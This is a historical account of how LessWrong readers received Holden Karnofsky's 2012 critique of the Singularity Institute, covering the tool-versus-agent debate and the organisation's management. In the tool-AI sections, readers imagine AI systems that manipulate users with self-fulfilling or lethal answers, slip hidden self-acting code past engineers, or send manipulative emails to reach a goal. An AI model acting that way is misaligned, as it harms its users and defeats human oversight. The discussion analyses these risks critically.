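# How LessWrong received Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute

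## What did Karnofsky post, and how high did readers vote it?

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* is an essay by Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. It explains why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit working on risks from advanced AI. Karnofsky posted it on 11 May 2012 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality where most of the Institute's supporters gathered. Readers soon gave it a higher score than any earlier post on the forum.

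GiveWell had kept to specific areas such as international aid, but by 2012 a newer branch, GiveWell Labs, was considering giving opportunities of any kind. People who followed GiveWell kept asking about the Institute. The Institute (SI or SIAI, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013) wanted the first AI vastly more intelligent than humans to have goals compatible with what humans want. Its staff called such a system Friendly AI. The organisation was small. Early in 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that it spent around $500,000 a year and had taken in $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel.

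Karnofsky published his critique of the Institute on a site that had grown out of the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher. Yudkowsky began posting essays on rationality in November 2006 on Overcoming Bias, the blog of the economist Robin Hanson. Those essays, known as the Sequences, became the seed material for LessWrong in February 2009, according to LessWrong Wiki's *FAQ*. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's Executive Director in November 2011, also wrote for the forum.

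Readers of LessWrong could vote any post or comment up or down, and the resulting score was its karma. The site had two sections. Discussion was for links, questions and short pieces, while Main was for long posts that had taken some effort to write. A user needed 20 karma to post in Main, and a post's score there counted tenfold towards the author's own total, so an unpopular post could lose its author a lot of karma. Editors promoted some Main posts to the front page based on their substance, clarity, popularity and importance. In a later thread, *What is the Main/Discussion distinction, and what should it be?*, one user described promoted posts as the site's "public facade". According to the FAQ, which editors kept revising after 2012, readers should not vote solely on whether they agree, and should vote up a comment they disagree with if it raises important points.

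### Earlier contact with the Institute

Karnofsky had been looking at the Institute for about two years. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides, that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors, and that he might change his mind in either direction. Some readers replied that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction would outweigh most other charity. Karnofsky answered that he was not comfortable putting the Institute's chance of success above any threshold, however low. Donating anyway would mean falling for what he and others called Pascal's Mugging, in which people act on the size of a promised payoff without real grounds for estimating its probability. When a reader asked in January 2012 whether he had changed his mind, he still endorsed all three points of the original post.

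In an interview with Jasen Murray and others at the Institute early in 2011, Karnofsky said that he accepted many of their controversial premises but was far from believing they had the right team or approach. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as patents, publications or commercial products. He gave little weight to his own intuitions about the technical argument because he knew little about AI research. The staff told him that they too rejected Pascal's Mugging as a reason to donate and that they had no immediate plans for more money. They also named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a supporter who had looked for a good rebuttal of their ideas and found none.

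Karnofsky and Tallinn spoke by phone in May 2011 and continued the discussion by e-mail (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Dario Amodei, later chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. In the e-mails, Karnofsky sketched a two-line program that predicts the result of a hypothetical action and prints the prediction. He compared it to Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn thanked him for a scenario he had not considered and sent objections over the next few days. Karnofsky used the idea again a year later in his LessWrong post, and it became the post's best-known argument.

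### The critique

By 2012 Karnofsky no longer thought anyone could dismiss his doubts as a layman's misunderstanding. He had talked at length with the Institute's supporters and read whatever they pointed him to, including most of the Sequences. He had still found no clear answer to three objections.

Karnofsky put the probability of a catastrophic outcome above 90% even if the Institute built an AI far beyond human intelligence, had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and got a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people to check the argument. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a LessWrong regular, that cryptographers still find errors in security proofs after decades of practice, and he thought it understated the danger. He wrote that the programmers might formalise their values correctly and find that the values themselves lead to disaster, or that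 the AI might have a flawed model of the world that nobody notices until the AI has already changed much of the world. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure. He based it on an intuition that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and a plan to switch on an all-powerful agent allows no trial run.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called tool AI. A tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure and displays the result, with its reasoning, for a person to use or ignore. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. He argued that practically all existing software can run as a tool, that a very intelligent AI probably could too, and that the Institute assumed in its publications that such an AI would be an agent. He distinguished tool AI from oracle AI, a question-answering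 system that the Institute's writers discussed and usually pictured as having goals of its own. A tool as he described it has no goals, and so has no reason to mislead its user.

He had already heard three objections to this in conversation, and he answered each. The first was that advanced AI will come from programs rewriting themselves, and that this must produce agents. He replied that such a process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. The second was that a tool would do dangerous things to gather data. He replied that it could work from the data it had and recommend collecting more. The third was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would be unlikely to slow down to apply the Institute's theory of Friendliness.

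His remaining objection was that the Institute's scenario was far more specific than it looked. It required a sudden jump to general AI, and Karnofsky saw no public argument for one. Specialised programs might change the world so much beforehand that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. Or building an intelligent system might turn out to be the same as building a helpful one, as seemed to be the case with Apple's assistant Siri. He also put the chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant at over 90%. He thought the Institute's work would most likely have no effect, but that if it did have one, it would make human extinction more likely.

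In the second half of the post, Karnofsky criticised the organisation itself. He found its arguments weak and its endorsements unimpressive, and thought it had passed up chances to test itself against measurable goals. Its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, although its stated purpose was to build Friendly AI or develop the theory for it. He also objected to a belief among staff and supporters that they had superior general rationality, meaning unusual skill at forming true beliefs and reaching goals across many fields. He wrote that the Sequences were enjoyable and mostly right but did not prove such skill, just as good essays about basketball would not prove that their author could play. He also cited a 2009 theft of $118,803, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080. In the organisation's favour, he cited the sincerity of the people involved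 and a new leadership that seemed more interested in transparency.

Karnofsky advised donors to withhold money, at least for the time being, and thought this would serve the Institute's own mission better than giving. He did not say that it should have no funding. He considered reducing existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity) a promising cause, and said that people committed to it could put their money into a donor-advised fund, which holds donations for later grants, and wait for a better organisation.

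Karnofsky posted the essay only on LessWrong because he believed everyone who would care about it would see it there. GiveWell endorsed the decision not to recommend the Institute, but he asked readers to attribute the arguments to him alone. Nine people had given him feedback on a draft, including Amodei and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. Muehlhauser had also reviewed it, and the post opens with his response. He generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but ones the Institute had never answered in clear writing. He put the point about tool AI in the second group. Karnofsky considered this candour a significant point in the Institute's favour.

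He also said in advance how to change his mind. He could not promise to read every comment, but he would read up to 50,000 words of reply if the Executive Director or a majority of the Board endorsed them as the Institute's position. After that he might revise his view, agree to read more, or stop.

### The votes and the first reactions

A site editor wrote in the thread that they had upvoted the post on sight but had meant to wait until the following Tuesday to promote it. Institute staff were busy running a training camp, and the editor expected most subscribers to promoted posts to look at the comments only once. The post reached the front page early anyway, and the editor could not say who had put it there.

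Phil Goetz, a long-standing contributor, commented that the post had 191 upvotes. He was presumably reading the displayed score, which subtracts downvotes. At the tenfold rate for Main, a score of 191 was worth 1,910 karma to Karnofsky. Muehlhauser announced in the thread that the post was now the most upvoted in LessWrong's history, above anything by Yudkowsky or himself. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Holden Karnofsky* also records that it became LessWrong's most-upvoted article ever, but doesn't give a final score or a date when another post passed it.

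Much of the early praise was for how Karnofsky wrote. One commenter was "blown away" by his eloquent, non-confrontational style and thought the Institute badly needed to hire someone like him. Goetz was impressed by the post's thoroughness. Yudkowsky thanked Karnofsky and wrote that the post already had "a warm place in my heart" beside his own earlier debate with Hanson. He regretted the timing, because the training camp would keep him from replying properly for several days.

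Some of the warmest comments came from readers the post had not persuaded. A supporter who would still have encouraged donations wrote that the Institute should count itself lucky to get "a critique this good twice a decade". Another reader expected the Institute to answer the three objections to Karnofsky's satisfaction in fewer than 50,000 words, but called the post good for the world even after allowing for the damage to fundraising. One commenter, however, found the critique unimpressive, arguing that advice to build tools does nothing to solve the problem of agents.

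The thread quickly became hard to follow. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* (2012), Paul Crowley (ciphergoth) proposed giving each part of the essay its own post in Discussion so that each would get the attention it deserved. He published five of these posts within nine minutes on the morning of 11 May. The Institute's full replies came in June, when Yudkowsky answered on tool AI, and in July, when Muehlhauser went through the essay point by point in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012). In September Karnofsky added links to both replies at the top of his post and noted that he had responded in their comments.

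A copy of the post from July 2026 lists later posts that link to it. These are the ones that trace the main line of the discussion, with their scores in that copy:

| Date in 2012 (UTC) | Post | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May, 07:16 | Crowley: the danger of a "Friendly" agent | 12 |
| 11 May, 07:18 | Crowley: tool AI | 18 |
| 11 May, 07:19 | Crowley: the too-specific scenario | 8 |
| 11 May, 07:22 | Crowley: other objections | 6 |
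| 11 May, 07:25 | Crowley: the organisation | 19 |
| 16 May | *Tools versus agents* | 49 |
| 12 June | Yudkowsky's reply on tool AI | 152 |
| 10 July | Muehlhauser's reply | 71 |

Crowley's low scores are probably a poor measure of interest in the subjects, because his posts repeated Karnofsky's text under new headings and readers who admired that text could already have voted for it. The gap between the two official replies' scores is more informative, since both were original pieces by well-known authors and appeared within a month of each other.

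Comparisons across years are much weaker. In 2012 every vote counted for one point, but since LessWrong's developers changed the system in 2018, votes from users with more karma have counted for more. According to jimrandomh and other contributors, an ordinary vote is now worth one or two points and a "strong" vote up to 16. Twenty-two strong votes from users with 10,000 karma each would total 198 points, more than the 191 Goetz saw on Karnofsky's post. The developers also planned to recount old upvotes at one to three points each, depending on the voter's karma, and to let people turn their old votes into strong ones, so the scores now shown on posts from 2012 may not be the ones readers saw at the time. Goetz's 191 is therefore not on the same scale as the 152 on Yudkowsky's reply, or usefully comparable with the 163 on a 2024 post about keeping AI systems correctable, which also links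 to Karnofsky's. Muehlhauser's 2012 report that Karnofsky's post ranked first is firmer evidence, because the posts it overtook had collected their votes under the same rule, though a 2012 post may have had more readers to vote on it than a 2009 one.

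## How did readers answer the argument about AI?

Karnofsky distinguished tools from agents by describing each as a two-step process. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given an existing data set. An agent then takes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, as Google Maps does when it scores possible routes and displays the best one. Neither of a tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so he called it a category error to say that a tool wants something.

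Much of the technical discussion in the thread was about whether the second step is as harmless as it looks.

### Answers that make themselves true

One commenter objected that giving an answer is already a way of acting. A system that can predict how people react to its words might include those reactions when it compares possible answers. The commenter imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that the patient will not get rid of it and will soon die in terrible pain, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. It predicts that the patient will panic and commit suicide, which would eliminate the disease at no cost, so this answer gets the best possible score.

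Some readers criticized the example. One pointed out that the answer is wrong by its own measure, because it denies that the disease will go away and then counts the suicide as a cure. Another thought a well-designed tool would count the damage to the rest of the body as a drawback. Someone replied that a program does this only if somebody has told it to.

A better defence was that Karnofsky's two steps separate the choice of an answer from the choice of words. A program built that way selects a treatment and then describes it, without searching for the description that would have the best effects. But Google Maps has no model of its user to exploit. As one reader put it, "Google Maps does not manipulate you, because it does not see you." It is therefore weak evidence that a much more capable program would keep the two choices separate.

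The same problem can arise with a system that only makes predictions. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure. One reader feared that a powerful predictor, built to give the answers most likely to be correct, would favour such forecasts regardless of their effect on people. Another replied that designers would have to build this in on purpose, since the more likely design estimates what will happen without accounting for how its own output would change the result. A third argued that a program's output is an ordinary fact about the world, and that the program has plenty of data on it, so a general predictor might take it into account by default. The second reader partly conceded, but still thought this a very different problem from an AI that escapes onto the internet and ruthlessly pursues a goal.

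One commenter proposed that the system should report what would happen if it printed a blank page. In the bank's case, it would forecast whether the bank fails when nobody publishes a forecast. It could also run a second calculation that includes the real answer, and attach a warning if the two results differ by too much. This removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts but makes the answers somewhat less accurate. The commenter admitted that another danger remains. If somebody asks for the design of the best possible predictor, the answer might include code that makes the new system act by itself, hidden well enough for engineers to miss. The commenter expected people to notice unreliable answers long before any system could do that.

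### Choosing from the list

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of a 2012 paper on Oracle AI, posted *Tools versus agents* on 16 May. He imagined asking an AI to "prevent human suffering". The AI comes up with two plans: kill all humans, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but a tool would show both, and people would pick the second.

Armstrong doubted that the list would be so short. Its top entries might all be ways of killing or disabling everyone, and the good plan might not appear. People could reword the question and try again, which is an advantage over an agent. But each round selects for plans that look good to the people reading them, and those plans can have effects that nobody thought to ask about.

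A commenter in the original thread raised a related difficulty with asking an AI to "summarise" its plans. A route can be summarised by its length and driving time, but a plan that transforms the world has consequences that people may not have the concepts to follow. A program able to explain them would need great intelligence of its own, and nobody would be checking what it included or left out. Karnofsky had promised transparent views into the system's reasoning, and another reader defended this as the whole point of a tool, but nobody in the exchange described how to build the summariser.

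### Tool or oracle?

Several readers thought Karnofsky's "tool AI" was Oracle AI under a new name. One could not see how a powerful tool would differ usefully from an oracle, and suspected that tools sound safer only because people picture them as weak. Wei Dai, whose comment on security proofs Karnofsky had quoted, noted that LessWrong had discussed the safety of both kinds of system many times.

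A commenter under Armstrong's post, *Tools versus agents*, tried to distinguish oracles from tools by their goals. An oracle has a lasting goal connected with giving good advice, while a tool works out which plan would maximise P and has no lasting goal beyond that calculation. On this account, only an oracle could have a reason to influence its user. The distinction describes the two programs clearly enough, but it helps less with the disease example, where the harm comes from how the system scores its answers, whether or not it has a lasting goal.

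Readers were still arguing about the meaning of "Oracle AI" in July. One insisted that it had always meant an AI with the goal of answering questions, not just any AI locked in a box. Another replied that Karnofsky was trying to describe a category that fitted neither meaning.

### Why people turn tools into agents

A system administrator argued from experience that tools tend to become agents. The administrator would first write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. "Question-answerer->tool->agent is a natural progression", the administrator wrote. The administrator had learned from many mistakes how to do this without causing damage, but surprises still happened.

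Others doubted that such scripts were agents in the relevant sense, since they build no detailed model of the world and do not improve themselves. The administrator agreed that self-improvement was different, and would want to make any improvements personally, one at a time. Another reader objected to the word "natural" and argued that a person has to decide on each step, so people who wanted to keep a tool as a tool could decline. A commenter repeated the original argument under *Tools want to become agents* (2014), where another suspected that the labels "tool" and "agent" really describe the person using the system.

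Karnofsky had allowed for some of this. He expected people to give a tool more freedom to collect data once they had seen it work, and thought tools could help them experiment their way towards a safe agent. He differed from the administrator in how carefully he expected people to do this.

An AI that can act has obvious benefits. One reader compared looking up a route to the airport with asking a taxi driver to go there. Another imagined a superintelligent car that, when told to reach Albany as fast as possible, sends manipulative emails to persuade other drivers to stay at home. Banning a program from changing anything outside its own working memory would prevent this sort of mistake in a route-finder, but a car has to act to be useful.

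In his e-mails with Karnofsky, Jaan Tallinn had described a quicker way to turn a question-answering system into an agent. Someone could connect the system to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal, such as one that keeps asking it which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. The two together would be an agent, even though the system would still only be answering questions.

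### What if somebody builds an agent anyway?

Some readers accepted that tools were safer but asked what followed from that. One imagined a student in 2080 who could buy enough computing power for $200 to run a crude version of AIXI. AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent, which weighs every computable model of its surroundings. Building a dangerous agent would then take a graduate student a week, and the world would be relying on a gentleman's agreement not to do it. Yudkowsky shared the general worry but rejected the example. He wrote that the physical universe does not contain that much computing power, and he was not sure that even cleverer approximations of AIXI would work on a computer the size of the moon.

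However, the argument depends only on one person ignoring the rule and having the means to do damage, not on AIXI. Karnofsky had anticipated this and argued that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, and that the remedy was security. Some readers answered that bans fail, and that the only protection was for careful people to build a Friendly agent first. This assumes that the careful people can succeed, which Karnofsky denied in his first objection.

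A few commenters considered how people might misuse a tool. One argued that a dictator with a superb planning tool would still be a human who thinks at human speed and could be assassinated. Someone replied that the tool would also supply unusually good plans for preventing assassination. Another reader favoured tools because the user already has human morality, which nobody would have to program, and because people could keep one another in check if almost everyone had such tools.

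### The request for a proof

A user called shminux took the Institute to be claiming that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. Shminux asked the Institute to prove this as a theorem and submit the proof to mathematicians and computer scientists, and said that failure to find a proof would support Karnofsky's doubts about the Institute's competence.

Yudkowsky replied that he did not believe the statement himself. He thought a failed tool would look mostly like a failed agent, because "math-with-the-wrong-shape" stays that way whatever English label people give it. Yudkowsky wrote that if Hutter designed a tool, it would kill him just as AIXI would. Although he did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer, he said that aiming to build a tool does not make the mathematics of a safe design much easier.

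This was a narrower claim than the one shminux had asked him to prove, and he offered no proof of it either. Other readers tried to judge how easily agency might appear by accident. One doubted that it would, since evolution had turned tools into agents only once in hundreds of millions of years. Another compared agency to the ability to run any program, which turns up unplanned in very simple systems such as Conway's Game of Life. A third answered that most systems with that ability are too awkward for practical use.

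### Objections 1 and 3

Karnofsky's first objection, that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably end in catastrophe, met with much less resistance. One reader agreed completely, thought the Institute could reduce the risk only very slightly, and suspected that its staff avoided the subject to stay motivated. Phil Goetz said he had been making the same objection on LessWrong for years. Another commenter was surprised that objections 1 and 2 had drawn so little criticism and asked whether most people agreed with them.

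Those who disagreed mostly disputed his next step, that the Institute's work would therefore increase the danger. One commenter thought Karnofsky had failed to distinguish theory that makes any advanced AI less likely to cause disaster from theory that brings such an AI closer. The first kind could help even if nobody ever built a Friendly agent. Another reader reached Karnofsky's conclusion for a different reason, that publicity about the risks might attract more groups to AI, and one of them might then build it sooner and get it wrong.

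One reader, who partly shared Karnofsky's conclusions, was surprised that so few people had noticed contradictions between objections 1 and 2. The two are at least in tension, because if a hundred experts cannot find the fatal error in a proof, it is hard to see why a user should find one in a tool's plan. Karnofsky's best answer is that people can try out a tool's advice a little at a time and learn from the results, whereas they get only one chance to switch on an all-powerful agent. That answer works for plans made of small, reversible steps, but it helps little with a plan whose harm appears only after people have carried it out.

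Readers divided over the third objection, about the Institute's very specific scenario, according to what they already believed about sudden progress. Karnofsky had compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. The critic XiXiDu went further and called a huge jump in capability science fiction at best. XiXiDu asked at what point IBM's question-answering system Watson would become a threat to humanity if somebody gradually upgraded it. Another user replied, "Says the wooly mammoth, circa 100,000 BC", implying that mammoths could have dismissed the threat from humans in the same way.

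More substantial answers were that an AI's early self-improvement might be too fast or too well hidden for people to react, and that past software is a poor guide because none of it could write code better than humans. Karnofsky had complained that he could find no public argument for such a jump in ability, and the thread tended to confirm this. One reader pointed to Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson, but a commenter who had been trying to write about that debate found that Yudkowsky had not stated his points clearly. Somebody was also preparing a summary of the debate, and the outline alone ran to 28 pages.

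Readers also disagreed about whether a more intelligent AI would be more helpful. XiXiDu argued that software improves by getting better at doing what its users mean, and saw no reason for this to stop. The standard reply was that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would learn to understand people as well as it needed to, but still wouldn't care about them.

### Yudkowsky's reply in June

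Yudkowsky published his full answer, *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, on 12 June. He thanked Karnofsky for a "rare gift" and addressed only tool AI. He renamed it the "non-self-modifying planning Oracle", siding with the readers who saw it as a kind of oracle.

Karnofsky complained that the Institute had ignored an obvious idea. Yudkowsky replied that it had not been obvious to AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, and that the leading AI textbook discussed the risks without mentioning it. He added that critics kept telling the Institute the solution was obvious, but each had a different solution in mind. He also denied that software normally offers advice and waits, arguing that people notice the software that consults them and overlook the rest. Computers reallocate memory without asking permission, for example, and trading programs place orders within microseconds.

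His other main point was that a planning oracle has safety problems of its own, and that studying them is part of a Friendly AI specialist's work. Muehlhauser repeated this in July. He said that people had wrongly come to see the Institute's research as a plan to build one particular self-improving agent, and that Karnofsky's first objection depended on his second.

Some readers thought Yudkowsky's reply missed Karnofsky's point. One thought Karnofsky was asking the Institute to investigate tools as a possibly safer kind of AI, and that Yudkowsky had answered a different suggestion. Another was puzzled by Yudkowsky's explanation of A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, because ordinary navigation devices already do the same thing. That reader could not tell what a "Google Maps AGI" was supposed to add.

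Karnofsky responded in the comments with a more specific proposal. If a workable approximation of AIXI existed, he would have a program compute the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, with no code for carrying it out. People would examine the policy, adjust the program if anything looked destructive, and carry out an acceptable policy by other means. They would automate more only after many successful rounds. He argued that this was better than working out a theory of Friendliness beforehand, because developers could learn from experiments.

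Yudkowsky objected to the first step. AIXI predicts its own sensory input by combining an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what those programs represent. One might model the world as atoms and another in terms no human would recognise. Its designers could therefore set it to optimise what its sensors register, but not a feature of the outside world. This objection is stronger than the disease example because it holds even without manipulation, since a user's question about what a policy would do to people has no clear translation into the system's terms. It applies fully only to designs as opaque as AIXI, and Karnofsky had been picturing software whose workings its programmers understood.

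### Later verdicts

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that he had changed his mind about several of these issues. In November 2021 a reader asked in a LessWrong open thread how the objections looked after nine and a half years. One commenter, who had published a rebuttal of tool AI some years earlier, thought the rebuttal still held. The commenter cited military drones, saying that governments had promised a human would always authorise an attack and that those promises had collapsed within a decade. The commenter added that language models such as GPT-3 had made the line between tools and agents look "very slippery", and that agency now seemed to emerge in any capable system unless its designers worked to keep it out. The drone example supports the system administrator's point about incentives, but it is little evidence about whether a tool would be safe if people left it as one.

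One commenter on an April 2023 post, *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, answered that both sides had been fairly wrong. Single systems had become useful for far more purposes than supporters of tool AI would have predicted, but they were still "extremely non-agentic", which surprised the other side. On rereading, the commenter noticed that Karnofsky had argued only that advanced AI need not be an agent, and thought this fitted the AI of 2023 well. Tool AI still had serious supporters. In May 2023 LessWrong readers were discussing a post about Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, titled *Yoshua Bengio argues for tool-AI and to ban "executive-AI"*.

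AI agents have since become widely used, so the 2023 description is no longer accurate. General-purpose language models did first become popular as systems that answer questions, much as Karnofsky expected. Companies then gave them the ability to act, as the administrator had done with scripts.

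## Did readers accept the charges against the organisation?

Readers had less to dispute in Karnofsky's criticism of the Singularity Institute's management than in his arguments about AI, because the Institute's Executive Director, Luke Muehlhauser, agreed with most of that criticism. The thread's longest exchange began when Muehlhauser and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about why the Institute had taken more than ten years to adopt ordinary office practices. Readers drew very different conclusions from what the two said.

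### The reforms and the handbook

Muehlhauser opened with a long comparison of the Institute before September 2011 and in May 2012. He had joined that September as a research fellow, and Louie Helm as Director of Development. Until then, by his account, the Institute had no working donor database, no strategic plan and no staff worklogs. Hardly anyone tracked what large projects cost, and the staff ignored their accountant's recommendations. By May 2012, he said, it had a Board-approved plan and monthly progress reports. He also expected more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He did not think this made the Institute look great, but said it was finally reaching "a 'basic' level of organizational function".

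Wei Dai thought Muehlhauser's list gave the wrong impression. Karnofsky had already complained that the Institute's only clear goals were very basic ones, such as designing a new website, and the list included the new website. An unsympathetic reader might conclude that the Institute thought not being completely incompetent was worth bragging about. Muehlhauser replied that he felt embarrassed about the past, not proud. Another reader defended the detail, since promises to improve are easy to make and completed improvements are at least some evidence that more will follow.

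Yudkowsky added that these improvements "would not and could not have happened" if funding had not risen above earlier levels, for instance because everyone had waited to see the improvements before giving. If he was right, Karnofsky's advice to withhold money could have prevented the reforms Karnofsky wanted.

Muehlhauser did not find this obvious. He said the donor database, the strategic plan, the worklogs and having a few people watch the bank accounts had cost very little. Research papers and proper bookkeeping cost less than other things the Institute had paid for, such as apartments in downtown Berkeley for visiting fellows. In reply, Yudkowsky listed what did cost money: Muehlhauser, Helm, the chief operating officer Amy Willey, and "trying things until something worked".

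Muehlhauser replied that someone of decent rationality doesn't just try things until something works. He had no management experience, but he had read what experts said about each problem, talked to people who had already solved it, and done what they told him. When he phoned the Institute's advisors, most of them said that nobody from the Institute had ever asked them for advice. The missing practices were all in *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Karnofsky had accused the Institute of claiming superior general rationality without evidence. Muehlhauser, its director, wrote that the obstacle to many of these practices had been "a gap in general rationality" rather than a lack of money.

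Yudkowsky posted a clarification after learning in conversation that Muehlhauser had understood him to be blaming everything on a shortage of money. He wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, that the people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, and that it survived long enough to find Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving. This is more plausible than his first claim because it says that donations gave the organisation time, not that they bought it a database. One reader wanted a blunter version, "thanks for funding us until we stumbled across some employees" who cared about good practice. Muehlhauser later added that several of Yudkowsky's apparent mistakes now looked harder to foresee, and that he thought better of Yudkowsky's general rationality as a result.

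Insiders remembered the Institute's history differently. One recalled that Anna Salamon, who managed the visiting fellows, had read beginners' books on management and personal productivity but not on running a nonprofit. Staff had also spent between 400 and 1,800 hours on several strategy documents, abandoning each one when it took too long. The same commenter believed the fellows programme was largely meant to find replacements for the existing managers. Another insider thought the commenter was imagining this in hindsight. The programme's internal scoring system had given points for LessWrong karma and conference papers but none for improving the organisation.

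Yudkowsky, it turned out, remembered reading the handbook in 2000, when he was founding the Institute. One commenter took this as a sign that the Institute had lacked somebody with Muehlhauser's drive. Muehlhauser pointed out that the first edition did not appear until 2001, so the memory had to be mistaken. He added that reading a how-to book does little for people who don't follow its advice. He did not think Yudkowsky should ever have spent his time on nonprofit administration; the failure, in his view, was not looking harder for somebody else to do it. This criticism is milder than his first comment suggested, but it still concerns a decision that set the Institute back by years.

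### Unusually bad, or ordinary?

Several readers thought the exchange confirmed Karnofsky's doubts. One suggested that it was very strong evidence for his point about general rationality. Another noted that the Institute had not used the basic books on running a nonprofit, and asked how likely it was that its staff had also neglected the basics when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers. This inference is far from certain, because people can keep terrible accounts and still know their subject. But the Institute had few research results that a sceptic could look at instead.

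Muehlhauser wondered whether the Institute's staff were rational in general or had only escaped a few particular biases, and whether keeping a small business running for five years might be better training than exercises against bias. He accepted that the Institute still having so many easy improvements to make in September 2011 was some evidence against the staff's general rationality. When a reader asked whether this evidence was enough to make him agree with Karnofsky, he answered "Probably not" and said he and Karnofsky were still discussing it privately.

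In a separate LessWrong discussion, one writer later applied the lesson to the site itself. The writer argued that LessWrong had followed academic psychologists in studying the biases that were easiest to prove, and that ordinary failures, such as never listing one's biggest problems, do more damage. On this view, the staff could do well on tests of rationality and still run a charity badly.

David Gerard (2012), in *You need to read Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, gave a kinder explanation, which he had first posted in the thread. He had seen the same pattern at the Wikimedia Foundation, Wikimedia UK and a music industry association in Western Australia. A charity starts as a group of enthusiasts and takes years to become a professional organisation with staff, and then everyone feels stupid because the changes look so obvious. The first attempt at Wikimedia UK failed before it got that far.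 "Most such groups are incompetent and fail," he wrote. "This is normal." Another commenter guessed that the Institute had been well below average for nonprofits that survive, but average or slightly better for nonprofits that people start, most of which have no backer like Peter Thiel to keep them going.

Gerard's evidence is a handful of organisations and some anecdotes, but his account is believable and explains how clever people could miss simple things for so long. But it answers a charge Karnofsky had not made, that the Institute was worse than a typical young charity. Karnofsky said that its people thought themselves more rational than others and had little to show for it, and an organisation that fails in the normal way fits that description. Gerard also wrote that a struggling charity can harm its own cause by appearing to have claimed the territory, which is a reason to be careful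 about keeping one alive.

Some readers doubted that better administration was evidence of research ability. One compared good accounting to assembling a robot from a kit, and the Institute's real task to designing a groundbreaking robot. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He said that his own papers barely counted as original research, since they mostly summarised and clarified other people's ideas, and that he expected somebody else to produce insights about Friendly AI. The Institute kept trying to hire people who could do this, but two more had turned it down in the previous three weeks.

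### Salaries, the theft and endorsements

Readers complained about pay, which Karnofsky had not criticised. One asked why people who believed they were saving humanity had accepted higher salaries when the money could have paid for more help. GiveWell's (2011) notes from an interview with the Institute listed annual salaries of $80,000 for Yudkowsky, $60,000 for Michael Vassar, about $50,000 for Willey and $36,000 for Salamon. Muehlhauser believed that everyone except Yudkowsky now made between $42,000 and $48,000, while most had made $36,000 when he arrived. Brandon Reinhart's earlier review of the Institute's finances, *SIAI*, showed that officers' total pay had fallen for several years, so the trend in pay depends on which staff are counted.

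Muehlhauser defended his salary by calculating his hourly pay. He earned $48,000 a year for 60 hours a week, or $15.38 an hour. He argued that on less money he would have to take buses to the eye doctor, an hour and a half each way, instead of a taxi, and that future civilisations would look back on such a saving as "profoundly stupid".

One reader answered that salaries had once been about 40% of their current level, and that at the old rate the Institute could hire two and a half times as many people, even if the extra ones were less able. Muehlhauser doubted that pay had ever been so low, but another commenter remembered two staff members living on around $20,000. That commenter thought $40,000 to $50,000 might well be the right amount and objected only that Muehlhauser had not supported the claim. Somebody else calculated that a $48,000 salary left about $3,000 a month after tax, so a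 single person would have $900 to spare after paying $1,500 for a one-bedroom apartment in Berkeley and $600 for food.

A reader in London considered the whole defence unnecessary and called the taxi argument a rationalisation. The reader argued that people want a life outside work, and that a charity has to pay what it takes to get the staff it needs. This was a better argument than the one about future civilisations, since Muehlhauser had said he would leave if he earned less, and several of the cheap reforms had happened because he was there.

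The two sides agreed on how much was stolen but not on when. Karnofsky placed the loss in 2009, while Muehlhauser wrote that somebody had stolen $118,000 in 2010 before the Institute noticed. Neither explained the difference. Muehlhauser said that the Institute had won court judgments for much of the money and was going back to court for the rest. He added that it had merged its bank accounts and that three or four people now checked them regularly. One commenter recalled that the Institute shared a chief financial officer with two other nonprofits, at a cost of about $33,000 a year, and that everyone had informally expected her to notice such problems. Karnofsky had asked for a clear public account of what happened, but the update he got on the court case didn't explain how the thief had taken the money.

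Readers resisted the complaint about endorsements more strongly. Karnofsky had heard both of the Institute's famous supporters speak and thought they disagreed with its central argument. Thiel wanted faster innovation in general, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. One commenter replied that if such people supported the Institute without accepting its arguments, perhaps Karnofsky could too. The commenter valued the Sequences, the annual Singularity Summit and the rationality camps in their own right.

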